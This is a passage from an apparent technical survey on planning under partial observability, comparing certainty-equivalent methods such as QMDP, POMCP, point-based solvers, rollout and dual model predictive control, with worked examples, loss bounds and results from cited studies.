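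Finding the best action sequence is also NP-hard, as Hauskrecht notes, and there are $|A|^H$ sequences, nearly 10 million for 5 actions and 10 steps. Blind policies, which repeat one action forever, give a lower bound that takes much less computation. Ross and colleagues use them as a starting point for more accurate methods but warn that the bound is usually loose.

### Predicting a single observation

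The belief-space planner of Platt and colleagues does expect to learn, but it assumes that it knows what it will observe. At each step of the plan, it supposes that the most probable observation will arrive and updates the belief accordingly:

$$b_{t+1}=\tau(b_t,a_t,z^*),\qquad z^*=\arg\max_z\Pr(z\mid b_t,a_t)$$

The future beliefs then depend only on the actions, so planning becomes a search for a path through the space of beliefs. If the actual observations move the belief far from this path, the planner makes a new plan.

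For Gaussian beliefs, the most likely reading agrees with the predicted mean, so the plan moves the mean just as it would move a known state, and the variance shrinks according to the Kalman filter. In Corva's example, where the predicted variance is 2 and the sensor's error variance is $1+x^2$, the predicted variance falls to about 0.67 if the reading is taken at 0, but only to about 1.43 if it is taken at 2. The planner can therefore account for the benefit of going to 0 first.

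Platt and colleagues make the planner account for this benefit by penalizing the variance at the end of the plan. Another way, suggested in the MIT slides, is to make the goal itself a belief, such as being at least 90% sure of having arrived. For a state with six numbers, a Gaussian belief has six means and 21 variances and covariances, so the search has to handle 27 numbers instead of six.

The version of this method that Platt and colleagues build from linear-quadratic control gives the usual LQG policy when the system is linear and Gaussian, but only locally good plans for other systems. They also prove that, under conditions that include deterministic dynamics and bounded observations, the planner reaches its goal after replanning a finite number of times. Each surprise large enough to force a new plan reduces the variance by at least a fixed amount, so eventually no surprise can be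 large enough to force another.

The assumption can mislead the planner when the less likely observation matters most. Suppose the mine's owner gives the low price a probability of 0.6 and the high price 0.4. If the owner plans only for the most likely price, keeping the mine seems worth nothing, so the owner sells for 5, even though keeping it is worth $0.4\times40=16$. The assumption can also make the planner overestimate a plan's value. In a tiger problem with three steps, the planner assumes that two growls will agree and expects a total of about 4.7. The true value is 2.74, according to the MIT slides, because the growls may disagree. Listening is still the right first action.

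### Planning for every observation

Point-based solvers keep all the possible observations but compute values only at a chosen set $B$ of beliefs. For each one they store the best plan found so far, as a list of its returns from each state. The value of any belief is then

$$V(b)=\max_{\alpha}\sum_s b(s)\,\alpha(s)$$

where $\alpha$ ranges over the stored lists. Each list is the return of a plan that the agent could really follow, so the result is a lower bound on the true value.

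In the box game, $B$ needs only three beliefs: even odds, certainty about box −1 and certainty about box +1. In the first pass, the best plan is to open the known box at the two certain beliefs and to leave at even odds. The second pass combines these plans and gives looking first a value of 9 from either state. If $B$ contained only even odds, the solver would never compute the value of 10 for knowing the location, and the agent would leave. Solvers therefore usually sample $B$ by simulating the agent, so that $B$ is more likely to include beliefs the agent will reach.

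According to Ross and colleagues, a pass takes on the order of $|A||Z||S||B|(|S|+|B|)$ operations. With 5 actions ($|A|$), 10 observations ($|Z|$), 100 states ($|S|$) and 500 beliefs ($|B|$), that is about 1.5 billion operations, 30,000 times as many as a pass over the full-information problem. An exact method that starts with five lists could generate about 49 million lists in one pass, before discarding the useless ones.

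A tree search instead plans only from the current belief. It branches on each action and observation to a limited depth, then uses approximate values for the beliefs it reaches. Even QMDP values can be good enough approximations. In the box game, a one-step search with QMDP values at its leaves scores both waiting and looking at 9. A two-step search scores waiting at 8.5 and looking at 9, so the planner looks.

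### When the search is too short

For large problems, a widely used tree search is POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning). It represents the belief by a collection of sampled states, called particles, and doesn't compute exact belief updates. Each simulation starts from one particle and follows a path of actions and simulated observations down the tree. At each belief, it tries the action with the highest value of

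$$\bar Q(b,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(b)}{N(b,a)}}$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average return so far, $N(b)$ and $N(b,a)$ count the visits to the belief and to the action, and $c$ sets how much the search favours actions it has rarely tried. With unlimited simulations the averages approach the true values, including the value of information.

*Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (Pokharel, 2024) shows that a search with limited time can miss the value of gathering information. An agent starts in one of two hallways that look the same. Each hallway has a goal worth 100 and a trap worth −100 at its far end, but their sides are swapped between the hallways. A side passage reveals which hallway the agent is in, and every ordinary step has a penalty of 1. The agent needs at least eight more actions to reach the goal from the end of the passage. A simulation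 reveals the passage's value only if it enters the passage and then makes all the right moves. Most simulations that enter it record only the penalties for the extra steps, so the search soon shifts to other actions.

Over 100 runs, POMCP never entered the side passage and averaged 4.85, compared with 88 for the best policy. Nearly all runs end at the goal or in the trap, so an average near zero is about what an agent would get by guessing at the end. When Pokharel started the agent one step from the information, POMCP still failed to collect it and averaged −36.

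Pokharel then added a bonus for actions that reduce the entropy of the belief, a measure of how uncertain it is. The bonus fades as the search visits an action more often, so the search eventually chooses actions by their estimated returns. This version averaged 82.35 from the original start. In a longer hallway it averaged 52.66 out of a possible 86, compared with 12.60 for POMCP, but it wandered so much there that its discounted return was slightly lower than POMCP's. Pokharel tuned both algorithms by searching over their settings.

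POMCP and QMDP fail here for different reasons. QMDP assigns no value to the side passage, however long it runs, because it assumes the agent will soon know the hallway anyway. POMCP models future observations correctly but runs out of time to use that model.

### All the methods on the box game

The table shows what each method does at even odds. "Predicted" is the return the planner computes for its choice, and "actual" is the true expected return. Posterior sampling, which acts on one state drawn at random from the belief, is included for comparison.

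| Method | Action | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean state | open box 0 | 10 | −20 |
| Most likely state | open box −1 or +1 | 10 | −5 |
| Posterior sampling | open box −1 or +1 | 10 | −5 |
| Open-loop feedback | leave | 0 | 0 |
| QMDP | wait for ever | 9.5 | −0.5 per step |
| Fast informed bound | wait for ever | 9.5 | −0.5 per step |
| Hindsight optimization | wait for ever | 9.5 | −0.5 per step |
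| Most likely observation | look, then open | 9 | 9 |
| Point-based solver, three beliefs | look, then open | 9 | 9 |
| Tree search, enough simulations | look, then open | 9 | 9 |
| Exact solution | look, then open | 9 | 9 |

Using more of the belief doesn't always lead to better results. QMDP averages over both boxes, but it does worse than the most-likely-state planner after ten steps of waiting and worse than the mean-state planner after forty. Open-loop feedback does better than all three because it plans as if it will learn less than it actually will.

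The ranking depends on the game. Without the option to wait, QMDP would look and earn 9. If looking cost more than 10, leaving would be optimal, and open-loop feedback would match the exact solution.

### A misleading test

The tiger problem is a poor test of QMDP, although textbooks and papers often use it to show that a planner must gather information. If the agent could see the state, it could earn 10 at every step wherever the tiger is, so QMDP assigns the same future value to every action and compares only immediate rewards. If $p$ is the probability of the tiger's more likely position, opening the other door has an expected reward of $110p-100$ and listening has a reward of −1, so QMDP listens until $p$ exceeds 0.9.

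With 85% accurate listening, $p$ is 0.85 when one side leads by one growl and 0.97 when it leads by two. QMDP therefore opens a door when the lead reaches two, which is also the optimal rule that Kaelbling and colleagues computed. Open-loop feedback follows the same rule. It plans as if listening will provide no useful information, but listening still has the smallest expected penalty until the lead reaches two.

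QMDP ranks the actions correctly here even though it greatly overestimates their returns. With a discount factor of 0.95, its estimate for the starting belief is 189, almost ten times the true value of about 19.4 that Krale and colleagues report. They give 87.2 for the fast informed bound.

QMDP and the optimal policy differ when listening is less accurate. At 65% accuracy, a lead of four growls gives $p\approx0.92$, so QMDP opens a door. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the optimal agent waits for a lead of five.

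Arora and colleagues use a simpler tiger problem to argue that planners based on full-information solutions are unsuitable when information is valuable. In it, opening the safe door gives a reward of 100, opening the other gives 0, and listening gives −1 and always reveals where the tiger is. They conclude that QMDP and hindsight optimization would open a door at random, but by their own equation both methods would listen and then open the right door, because opening either door immediately scores 50 on average, while listening first scores $-1+100=99$.

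They also state a theorem that such planners lose at least the net value of an informative action that no full-information policy would take. This holds for planners that choose only actions optimal in some state, such as the most-likely-state planner, but not for QMDP, which can choose an action that is second best in every state.

Their other example illustrates QMDP's weakness better. A drone starts at the centre of a grid of nine cells and has to reach a car whose position is unknown. Moving to a neighbouring cell has a penalty of 1, and climbing to see the whole grid has a penalty of 2. QMDP scores both actions as if the car's position will be known after either one. It therefore selects moving, which has the smaller penalty and might bring the drone closer. Arora and colleagues advise engineers to check for valuable informative actions before building a planner, which doesn't require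 solving the POMDP. For QMDP, an engineer should also check whether some action with a smaller penalty would let the planner put off the decision.

### Comparisons on larger problems

Hauskrecht compared several of the methods on a problem where a robot moves through a maze of 20 rooms, with six actions and eight possible observations. The robot moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. It earned 150 for reaching a target room and recognising it, and it could spend a step checking for walls with an imperfect sensor. Exact algorithms couldn't solve even this problem. Hauskrecht ran each controller from 2,000 random starting beliefs for 60 steps.

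The fast informed bound gave tighter values than QMDP and, on average, better control. Adding a one-step search tended to improve control but made each decision slower. Hauskrecht cautions that the better control has no theoretical backing and might not carry over to other problems.

Krale and colleagues computed upper bounds for 14 problems, including navigation problems that Littman and colleagues introduced in the paper on QMDP. They compared these bounds with the best policies that SARSOP, a point-based solver, found within 20 minutes. On a problem about sharing a communication channel, the fast informed bound was 394 and SARSOP's policy was worth 389. On the navigation problem Hallway2, the fast informed bound was 0.98, their tightest bound was 0.88, and SARSOP's policy was worth 0.34. SARSOP hadn't finished on Hallway2, so part of the gap may come from its policy falling short of the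 best possible one.

These figures measure how loose a bound is, so they can't be used to rank the methods as controllers, as the tiger problem shows. The tighter bounds helped SARSOP on some problems. For a maintenance problem with 16 states, starting from the two-step-delay bound cut SARSOP's solution time from 616 to 106 seconds.

Experiments with people are rarer. In *Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026), 30 people learned to steer a cursor with 20 finger joints. Ten got no help, ten felt vibrations on a finger chosen by a hand-written rule, and ten felt vibrations chosen by a planner that treated the learner's skill as the hidden state. The planner's group ended its movements closer to the target than both other groups, a difference significant at the 10% level. Its paths were also straighter on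 average, but that difference wasn't significant.

The method that Kamboj and colleagues call QMDP is closer to posterior sampling, because before each trial it draws one skill level at random from the belief and picks a vibration suited to that level. They didn't test another way of planning from the same belief, so their experiment can't separate the benefit of this choice rule from the benefit of estimating skill.

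### When a planner should not probe

Information is sometimes worth so little that a planner loses nothing by ignoring it. In *Which States Matter?*, Nicol and Chadès (2012) simulated the management of sea otters off Washington State. Each year the managers could bring in more otters, reduce the risk of oil spills or the damage from them, pay for better monitoring, or do nothing. The simulations compared a strategy that treated each count as exact with a POMDP policy from a point-based solver.

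Over 20 simulated runs, the two strategies earned the same in the long term, whether monitoring cost 10%, 20% or 100% as much as the other actions. With exact counts, the only two actions that mattered were bringing in otters when the population was below about 497 and reducing spill damage when it was above. A wrong count was therefore harmless unless the population was near that threshold. The otters also multiplied quickly enough to recover from a wrong decision.

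The POMDP policy scored higher in the early years. Nicol and Chadès attribute this to the scoring, which credited the policy with some probability of being in the target range, while the other strategy scored only when it reached the range. They add that more threatened species have benefited from POMDP planning. The fish stocks that collapsed in the simulations by Memarzadeh and Boettiger had less room for error.

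In other settings, probing might be harmful in ways the model leaves out. Arora and colleagues count shared autonomy, in which a person and a robot control a machine together, among the successes of planners based on full-information solutions. Suppose someone uses a joystick to guide a robot arm towards one of two cups, and the arm doesn't know which. QMDP averages over the two goals, so it helps with any movement that brings the arm closer to both. An exact planner might swerve towards one cup to see whether the user pulls back. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) value QMDP here because it will not oppose the user just to gather information.

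The user's joystick movements also reveal the goal without probing, so QMDP's assumption that the uncertainty will soon disappear is nearly true. If the movements were rare or ambiguous, the arm might hover between the cups, just as the planner in the box game waits. Asking the user would then be better.

An exact planner could avoid annoying the user too if its reward function included a penalty for the annoyance. But engineers may not know how large to make the penalty, and if they set it too low, an exact planner would probe too much. QMDP is less sensitive to that mistake because it assigns no value to what a swerve would reveal. However, it also skips harmless questions that would have resolved the uncertainty.

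## Bounds on the loss and ways to reduce it

An engineer could calculate how much a certainty-equivalent policy loses by solving the POMDP exactly, but would then no longer need the policy. It is more useful to bound the loss using quantities that are easier to find, such as the accuracy of the estimate and the smoothness of the full-information problem. Bozkurt and colleagues prove such a bound.

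### The theorem

Let $\hat s_t$ be the planner's estimate of the state at time $t$, computed from the history $h_t$ by any rule, and let $d$ be the distance between two states. The worst-case expected error is

$$\eta_t=\sup_{h_t}\mathbb{E}\big[d(s_t,\hat s_t)\mid h_t\big]$$

The worst case is over every possible history, including those that a sensible planner would avoid.

Three *Lipschitz constants* measure smoothness by limiting how fast a quantity can change with the state. Taking the same action in two states a distance $x$ apart gives costs that differ by at most $L^cx$ and next-state distributions that differ by at most $L^Px$. The difference between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. The third constant, $\Lambda_t$, is the steepest slope of the full-information value $V_t$. An engineer can bound it by working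 backwards in time, because $\Lambda_t\le L^c+L^P\Lambda_{t+1}$.

Over $T$ steps, the expected cost of the certainty-equivalent policy exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most $2\alpha$, where

$$\alpha=\sum_{t=1}^{T}L^c\eta_t+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(L^P\eta_t+\eta_{t+1}\big)\Lambda_{t+1}$$

Suppose there are three steps, $L^c$ and $L^P$ are both 1, and the estimate is always within $r$ of the state. The slopes $\Lambda_1$, $\Lambda_2$ and $\Lambda_3$ are then at most 3, 2 and 1. The first sum is $3r$ and the second is $2r\times2+2r\times1=6r$, so $\alpha=9r$ and the loss is at most $18r$, or 1.8 when $r=0.1$.

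The proof treats the estimate as an *approximate information state*, a summary of the history that can nearly replace the belief in planning because a planner can use it to approximately predict both the cost of an action and the next summary. The estimate is within $\eta_t$ of the state on average, so the cost calculated at the estimate is within $L^c\eta_t$ of the true expected cost. To predict the next estimate, the planner uses the distribution of the next state as if the current state were $\hat s_t$. Starting from the wrong state adds an error of at most $L^P\eta_t$, and the next estimate differs from the next state by another $\eta_{t+1}$ on average.

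A misprediction of size $x$ at time $t$ changes the future cost by at most $\Lambda_{t+1}x$. Adding up these changes shows that the planner's forecast, $V_1(\hat s_1)$, is within $\alpha$ of both the lowest possible cost and the actual cost of the certainty-equivalent policy. The policy's cost therefore exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most $2\alpha$.

### When the bound is too loose to use

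With all the constants equal to 1, the bound over $T$ steps is $2rT^2$. If each step costs between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than $T$. With $r=0.1$, the bound exceeds $T$ after five steps and so gives no information. If the dynamics spread nearby states apart ($L^P=2$), the bound reaches about 610 at ten steps. If the dynamics bring nearby states closer together ($L^P=0.5$), the bound stays below 0.8 per step.

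A cliff in the cost has a similar effect. If the cost rises from 0 to 100 over a distance of 0.1, $L^c$ is 1,000, and an error of 0.1 at a single step adds 200 to the bound. In the box game, moving the prize by one box can change the reward for an action by 30, and the mean is one box away from the prize. The bound is therefore at least 60, although the mean-state planner loses 29 compared with looking first.

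When the planner must give up some reward to get information, $\eta$ is large, because the worst case includes histories in which the planner never did so. In the inspection example, if the random changes are Gaussian, the expected error after 100 steps without an inspection is about 8. Bozkurt and colleagues note that when the unknown is a parameter and $\eta_t$ shrinks exponentially, the bound stays finite however long the run. But if a seller never changes the price, the error in the estimated demand curve doesn't shrink, and the worst case includes that history. To use this result, an engineer has to show that every possible history is informative.

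A worst-case bound also doesn't reflect the benefit of averaging. *Generalized certainty equivalence based policies in partially observable systems*, an earlier conference paper by Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, considers a controller that averages all its past readings after correcting for its own actions. If the errors are independent and have mean zero, averaging 100 readings typically makes the error ten times smaller, but the paper's bound on $\eta$ is still $r$, the largest error of a single reading.

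### Smooth problems lose much less

The theorem doesn't reproduce the LQG result. It requires bounded costs, but a quadratic cost is unbounded when the state can be arbitrarily large. Its bound on the loss is also positive whenever the estimate has some error, even if acting on the mean is optimal.

For linear systems with quadratic costs, the conference paper gives the exact loss from acting on the latest reading instead of the mean. In the notation of the boat problem, it is

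$$\sum_t K_t^2\,(r+b^2S_{t+1})\,(N-P_t)$$

where $N$ is the variance of the sensor's error, $P_t$ is the variance of the belief after the reading and $r$ is again the price of acting. On the long voyage, $N=4$, $P_t=2$ and the factor in front is 1. Steering by the raw reading therefore raises the average cost by 2 per step, from 5.24 to 7.24. If the sensor's typical error were ten times smaller, the increase would be only about 0.0008. The belief would then depend almost entirely on the latest reading, so the reading and the mean would nearly coincide.

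*Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty* (2024) proves that the loss from a deterministic certainty-equivalent controller grows only with the fourth power of the level of uncertainty, if the problem is smooth and has no constraints. In Brainard's problem, for example, a multiplier with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the best action by an amount proportional to $\sigma^2$. The loss from a small error in the action is proportional to the square of that error, so it grows as $\sigma^4$. Bozkurt and colleagues' bound is linear in the error because it also covers costs with kinks.

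### A sensor that sometimes fails

Suppose a sensor is usually accurate to within $r$ but occasionally only to within a larger distance $R$. If the probability of a bad reading is at most $p$ after every history, a planner that acts on the latest reading has

$$\eta_t\le(1-p)\,r+pR$$

With $r=0.1$, $R=2$ and $p=0.05$, this gives 0.195, and the three-step bound becomes 3.51. About half of it comes from the rare bad readings.

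The condition on $p$ is stronger than it looks, because the history includes the latest reading. Suppose a robot knows that it is near position 0 and can move at most 1 unit per step. If the sensor reports 50, the reading is certainly bad, however rarely the sensor fails. The bound in the conference paper doesn't account for this. For a sensor that reports a random state with probability $p$, the paper gives $\eta\le pD$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two states. This bound holds on average over readings, but not after the worst one. A robot that updates its belief correctly would ignore the impossible reading, so the mean of its belief is a safer estimate here than the latest report.

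The bound can be more useful when the planner needs only a summary of the state. Suppose a controller steers 100 drones by their average position. If 99 position sensors are accurate to 0.1 metres and the other is accurate only to 10 metres, the average is still accurate to 0.2 metres. Bozkurt and colleagues cover such cases, but their bound then includes extra terms for whatever the summary leaves out.

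### Checks before and during use

The bound is often too loose, so an engineer also needs direct signs that certainty-equivalent planning may fail. A simple one is the curvature of the full-information value $V$ multiplied by the variance $P$. The average of $V$ over the belief differs from $V(m)$, its value at the mean, by about $\tfrac12V''(m)P$. For the pilot with one shift left, this correction is 1, the difference between the forecast of 4 and the average full-information cost of 5.

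That correction measures overconfidence, but the pilot's action was right anyway. To find out whether the spread should change the action, the engineer can calculate

$$Q(m,a)+\frac P2\,\frac{\partial^2Q}{\partial s^2}(m,a)$$

for each action $a$ and see whether the best action changes. In the boat problem the second term is the same for every shift. In Brainard's problem it is $0.25u^2$, which moves the best action from 10 to 8. Derivatives at the mean can miss a cliff a short distance away, so it is worth evaluating $Q$ at a few states spread across the belief as well.

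An engineer can also easily test whether actions affect later uncertainty by running the belief update on two very different sequences of actions and comparing the variances. The boat's variances match with an ordinary position sensor but differ immediately with a sensor whose signal is proportional to the action. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) shows that a certainty-equivalent controller with such a sensor can get stuck at zero, as the boat's pilot did.

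A dual effect matters only if the information has some value. For the model $y=\theta u+e$, an engineer can measure that value by the gap between the two sides of the heat equation of Wang and colleagues:

$$G=\frac{\partial J}{\partial P}-\frac12\,\frac{\partial^2J}{\partial m^2}$$

where $J$ is the future cost. A small reduction $x$ in the variance lowers the expected future cost by about $Gx$. If $J=\max(P-1,0)$, for example, $G$ is 1 when the variance is above 1 and 0 when it is below, so the planner should stop paying for information once it reaches that level.

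The amount of probing also depends on how much it raises the current loss. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the current loss is the fourth power of the miss, and $J=m^4+6m^2P+4P^2$, which gives $G=2P$. At $m=P=1$, $G$ is 2, twice its value in their quadratic example with $\lambda=2$. But the best input is only about 1.04, compared with 1.20 in the quadratic example, because the fourth-power loss penalizes departures from the mean about six times as heavily. They also cite recent work by Baltussen and others that directly measures how much a controller's action depends on the variance of its belief.

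When a belief has several peaks, the planner should also check how much probability lies close to the mean. In the corridor example, the square nearest the mean had a probability of zero. A planner that represents its belief by sampled states can count the samples near the mean at every step and switch to another method when there are too few.

Once the planner is running, the engineer can compare its forecasts with the returns it gets. In the box game, this would reveal a problem immediately, because the forecast is 10 and the return is −20. But the comparison can show a gap even when the actions are right, as in the boat example, and it can miss wrong actions, as when the shop's seller forecast sales perfectly while charging the wrong price.

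### Adding a safety margin

If the problem is a lack of caution, the planner can add a penalty for variance or keep the mean a set number of standard deviations from danger. Both methods take almost no extra computation. In the cliff example, the best margin is 2.7 standard deviations when the standard deviation is 1, and 3.5 when it is 0.1. A robot that always used 2.7 would have an expected cost of 0.62 when the standard deviation is 0.1, compared with 0.37 for the best margin and 50 for no margin.

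A multiple of the standard deviation is less reliable for a belief with several peaks. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, use a filter that works on sampled states instead. With $N$ samples and an allowed risk of $\delta$, the filter keeps the

$$p=\lceil(N+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

samples that have stayed furthest from danger, and finds the action closest to the planned one that is safe for all of them. With 8,000 samples and a risk of 1%, that means 7,921 samples. On a floating robot built to imitate weightlessness, they ran this calculation 50 times a second.

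The 1% risk applies to each interval between measurements. Over 50 intervals, the guaranteed probability of staying safe falls to $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. Guaranteeing 99% for the whole run would require about 99.98% per interval. The guarantee also assumes that a safe action always exists and that a new measurement never makes the current belief unsafe.

### Paying for information

A safety margin doesn't make the planner take measurements. The simplest remedy is to schedule them at regular intervals. If each measurement adds $c$ to the loss and the variance grows by $v$ per step, the best interval is about $\sqrt{2c/v}$ steps, which gives the technician's interval of four steps. The probes in Maynard-Zhang and colleagues' policy and the seller's forced price changes follow the same idea.

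Alternatively, the planner can add a reward for reducing the variance:

$$\max_a\ \Big(Q(m,a)+\lambda\big(P-\mathbb{E}[P'\mid a]\big)\Big)$$

where $P'$ is the variance after the next observation. In the box game, opening the box nearest the mean scores 10 and looking scores $9+\lambda P$. With $\lambda=2$, the planner looks at even odds, where $P=1$, and goes on to earn 9. But when it is 90% sure of one box, it opens that box for an expected 7, although looking would still earn 9. A weight of about 7.8 gives the optimal rule, which is to look until the probability reaches 0.97. If a wrong box cost 200 instead of 20, the right weight would be about 53.

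*A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) describes the same difficulty in planning robot trajectories, where too large a weight on exploration hurts mission performance and too small a weight suppresses exploration. Its planner explores only when it can verify that doing so is safe, beneficial and within a budget. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) likewise argues for making exploration a separate decision instead of a term in a larger objective.

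A fixed reward for information can also lead a planner to gather information that no later decision will use. *Implicit Dual-Control for Visibility-Aware Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025) makes this objection to an earlier navigation method that always tries to reduce uncertainty. Its own planner approximates the future cost, so it reduces uncertainty only where that improves performance.

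### Testing the two repairs separately

Vahs and colleagues tested a mean-state controller with and without each kind of repair. Their information-gathering module uses a score $W(b)$ that is positive while the robot is too unsure of its position and at most zero once it is sure enough. The robot takes the action $u$ closest to the mean-state action that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[W(b')]\le W(b)-\min\big(W(b),\kappa\big)$$

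where $b'$ is the next belief and $\kappa$ sets how fast the robot has to learn. They obtained $W$ by reinforcement learning in simulation. The robot can keep the same $W$ when its goal changes, but needs a new one when its surroundings change.

In the "light-dark" test, a robot on a line must stop near the centre, and its sensor is most accurate beside a forbidden region at one end. In the "antenna" test, a robot moving in a plane measures only its distance from an antenna. The table gives the share of 100 runs in which the robot reached the goal without entering a forbidden region.

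| Controller | Light-dark | Antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Mean state | 51% | 33% |
| Mean state with safety filter | 51% | 5% |
| Mean state with information gathering | 3% | 40% |
| Mean state with both | 99% | 95% |
| Best tree search tested | 56% | 0% |

In the light-dark test, the mean-state robot failed because it often stopped in the wrong place. It never entered the forbidden region, so the filter had nothing to correct. With only the information-gathering module, the robot went to where its readings were accurate, but nearly always crossed the boundary. In the antenna test, the filter alone kept the robot safe in 98% of runs, but the robot usually got stuck because it was too uncertain to approach the goal safely. The tree searches' scores are harder to interpret because the searches maximised expected reward under a limit on expected cost, a different objective from the one in the table.

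Vahs and colleagues also asked when the robot should gather information. In a third test, the robot could find its position only by bumping into walls. When it located itself before heading for the goal, it travelled 7.5 metres on average in successful runs. With $\kappa=0.4$, it used walls on the way to the goal and travelled 4.2 metres. It reached the goal about as often with $\kappa=0.4$ as when it located itself first, but stayed out of the forbidden region in 88% of runs instead of 97%. With $\kappa=0.1$, the path was even shorter, but the robot reached the goal in only 82% of runs.

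### Rollout from the certainty-equivalent policy

Rollout, a method that Bertsekas developed, can restore some caution and some information gathering without a hand-chosen weight. The planner starts with a base policy $\mu$, here the certainty-equivalent one. It tries each possible action once, simulates the base policy from then on, and chooses

$$a=\arg\max_a\Big(R_B(b,a)+\gamma\sum_z\Pr(z\mid b,a)\,V_\mu(\tau(b,a,z))\Big)$$

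where $V_\mu(b)$ is the average return of the base policy when the simulator draws the true state from $b$. Because the simulator doesn't assume that the mean is the true state, the planner can see how its base policy would really perform.

In the box game, the base policy gets −20 at even odds and 10 once the prize's location is known. Rollout therefore scores opening box 0 at −20, waiting at −20.5, opening either of the other boxes at −5, leaving at 0 and looking at 9. It looks and then opens the box with the prize, which is optimal.

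With exact simulations, rollout never does worse than its base policy, because it can always choose the base policy's action. *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (2026), which applies the method to repairing replicated computer systems, gives a version of this guarantee for inexact simulations. It adds that the gap to the optimal policy shrinks exponentially as the planner searches more steps ahead before switching to the base policy.

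The improved policy can still be far from optimal. Suppose the technician has 100 steps to go and the base policy never inspects. Rollout then compares inspecting once now with never inspecting. One inspection appears to reduce the loss at every remaining step, so the technician inspects at every step after the first until near the end. The average cost falls from 49.5 to about 7.6, but inspecting every fourth step would reduce it to 3.5. Simulating only two steps ahead happens to do better, with an inspection every fifth step and an average cost of 3.6. A base policy with occasional inspections would be a sounder remedy.

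Rollout needs much more computation than certainty equivalence. With five actions, 100 simulations of each and 20 steps per simulation, every decision takes 10,000 belief updates. Rollout can also miss information that takes several unusual moves to reach, because the base policy turns back after the first one.

### Dual model predictive control

Dual model predictive control replans at every step like the ordinary kind, but also predicts how each action will change the planner's uncertainty. For a linear system with quadratic costs and a sensor that depends on the action, it can minimise

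$$\sum_t\,(r+b^2S_{t+1})\Big[(u_t+K_tm_t)^2+K_t^2P_t\Big]$$

The first term in the square brackets is the loss from taking an action other than the certainty-equivalent action $-K_tm_t$, and the second is the loss from not knowing the state. Earlier actions affect $P_t$ through the belief update.

For the boat with two shifts left and a sensor whose signal is proportional to the shift, this gives the earlier expression $2.5u^2+0.5/(u^2+0.25)$ and the same best shift of 0.44 metres. The expression has a local maximum at the certainty-equivalent action, $u=0$, so an optimiser that starts there may stay there because the slope is zero. It should start from several different actions.

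Probing gives a worse result than doing nothing if the planner assumes that every reading will match its prediction, as in most-likely-observation planning, and adds up the expected squared offsets along the way. The planner then treats a fall in variance as if the boat had moved closer to the line. But a reading doesn't move the boat, and the new mean will usually differ from the predicted one. This error raises the weight on the variance from 0.5 to 2, so the planner shifts the boat by 0.80 metres. The expression above is then 2.17, compared with 2 for doing nothing.

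Researchers keep the computation manageable in several ways. *Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations* finds an approximate solution over a limited horizon and compares it with two certainty-equivalent controllers, one of which also replans over a limited horizon. This comparison helps separate the benefit of predicting the variance from any effect of the shorter horizon. *Dual Stochastic MPC for Systems with Parametric and Structural Uncertainty* uses a tree of possible outcomes to predict learning in only the first part of the horizon, then holds the planner's knowledge fixed. With five outcomes per step, three steps of learning need 125 branches, and 20 steps would need about $10^{14}$.

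*Dual MPC for Active Learning of Nonparametric Uncertainties* (Baltussen, Heemels and Katriniok, 2025) represents unknown dynamics by a Gaussian process, a model that gives a variance for each prediction. The controller can use this variance to steer towards states where the model's predictions are uncertain. Bayer and colleagues instead improve a whole policy before using it. They simulate many runs, fit a function to the resulting costs, use it to choose better actions and measurements, and repeat. Their method finds only locally optimal policies, and it uses just the most recent observations to keep the fitting manageable.

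At least one restricted case has an exact solution. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, derives an explicit policy for a linear system with a single input when an opponent chooses both the disturbances and the unknown parameters. This policy protects against the worst case, so it needs no belief about which parameters are likely.
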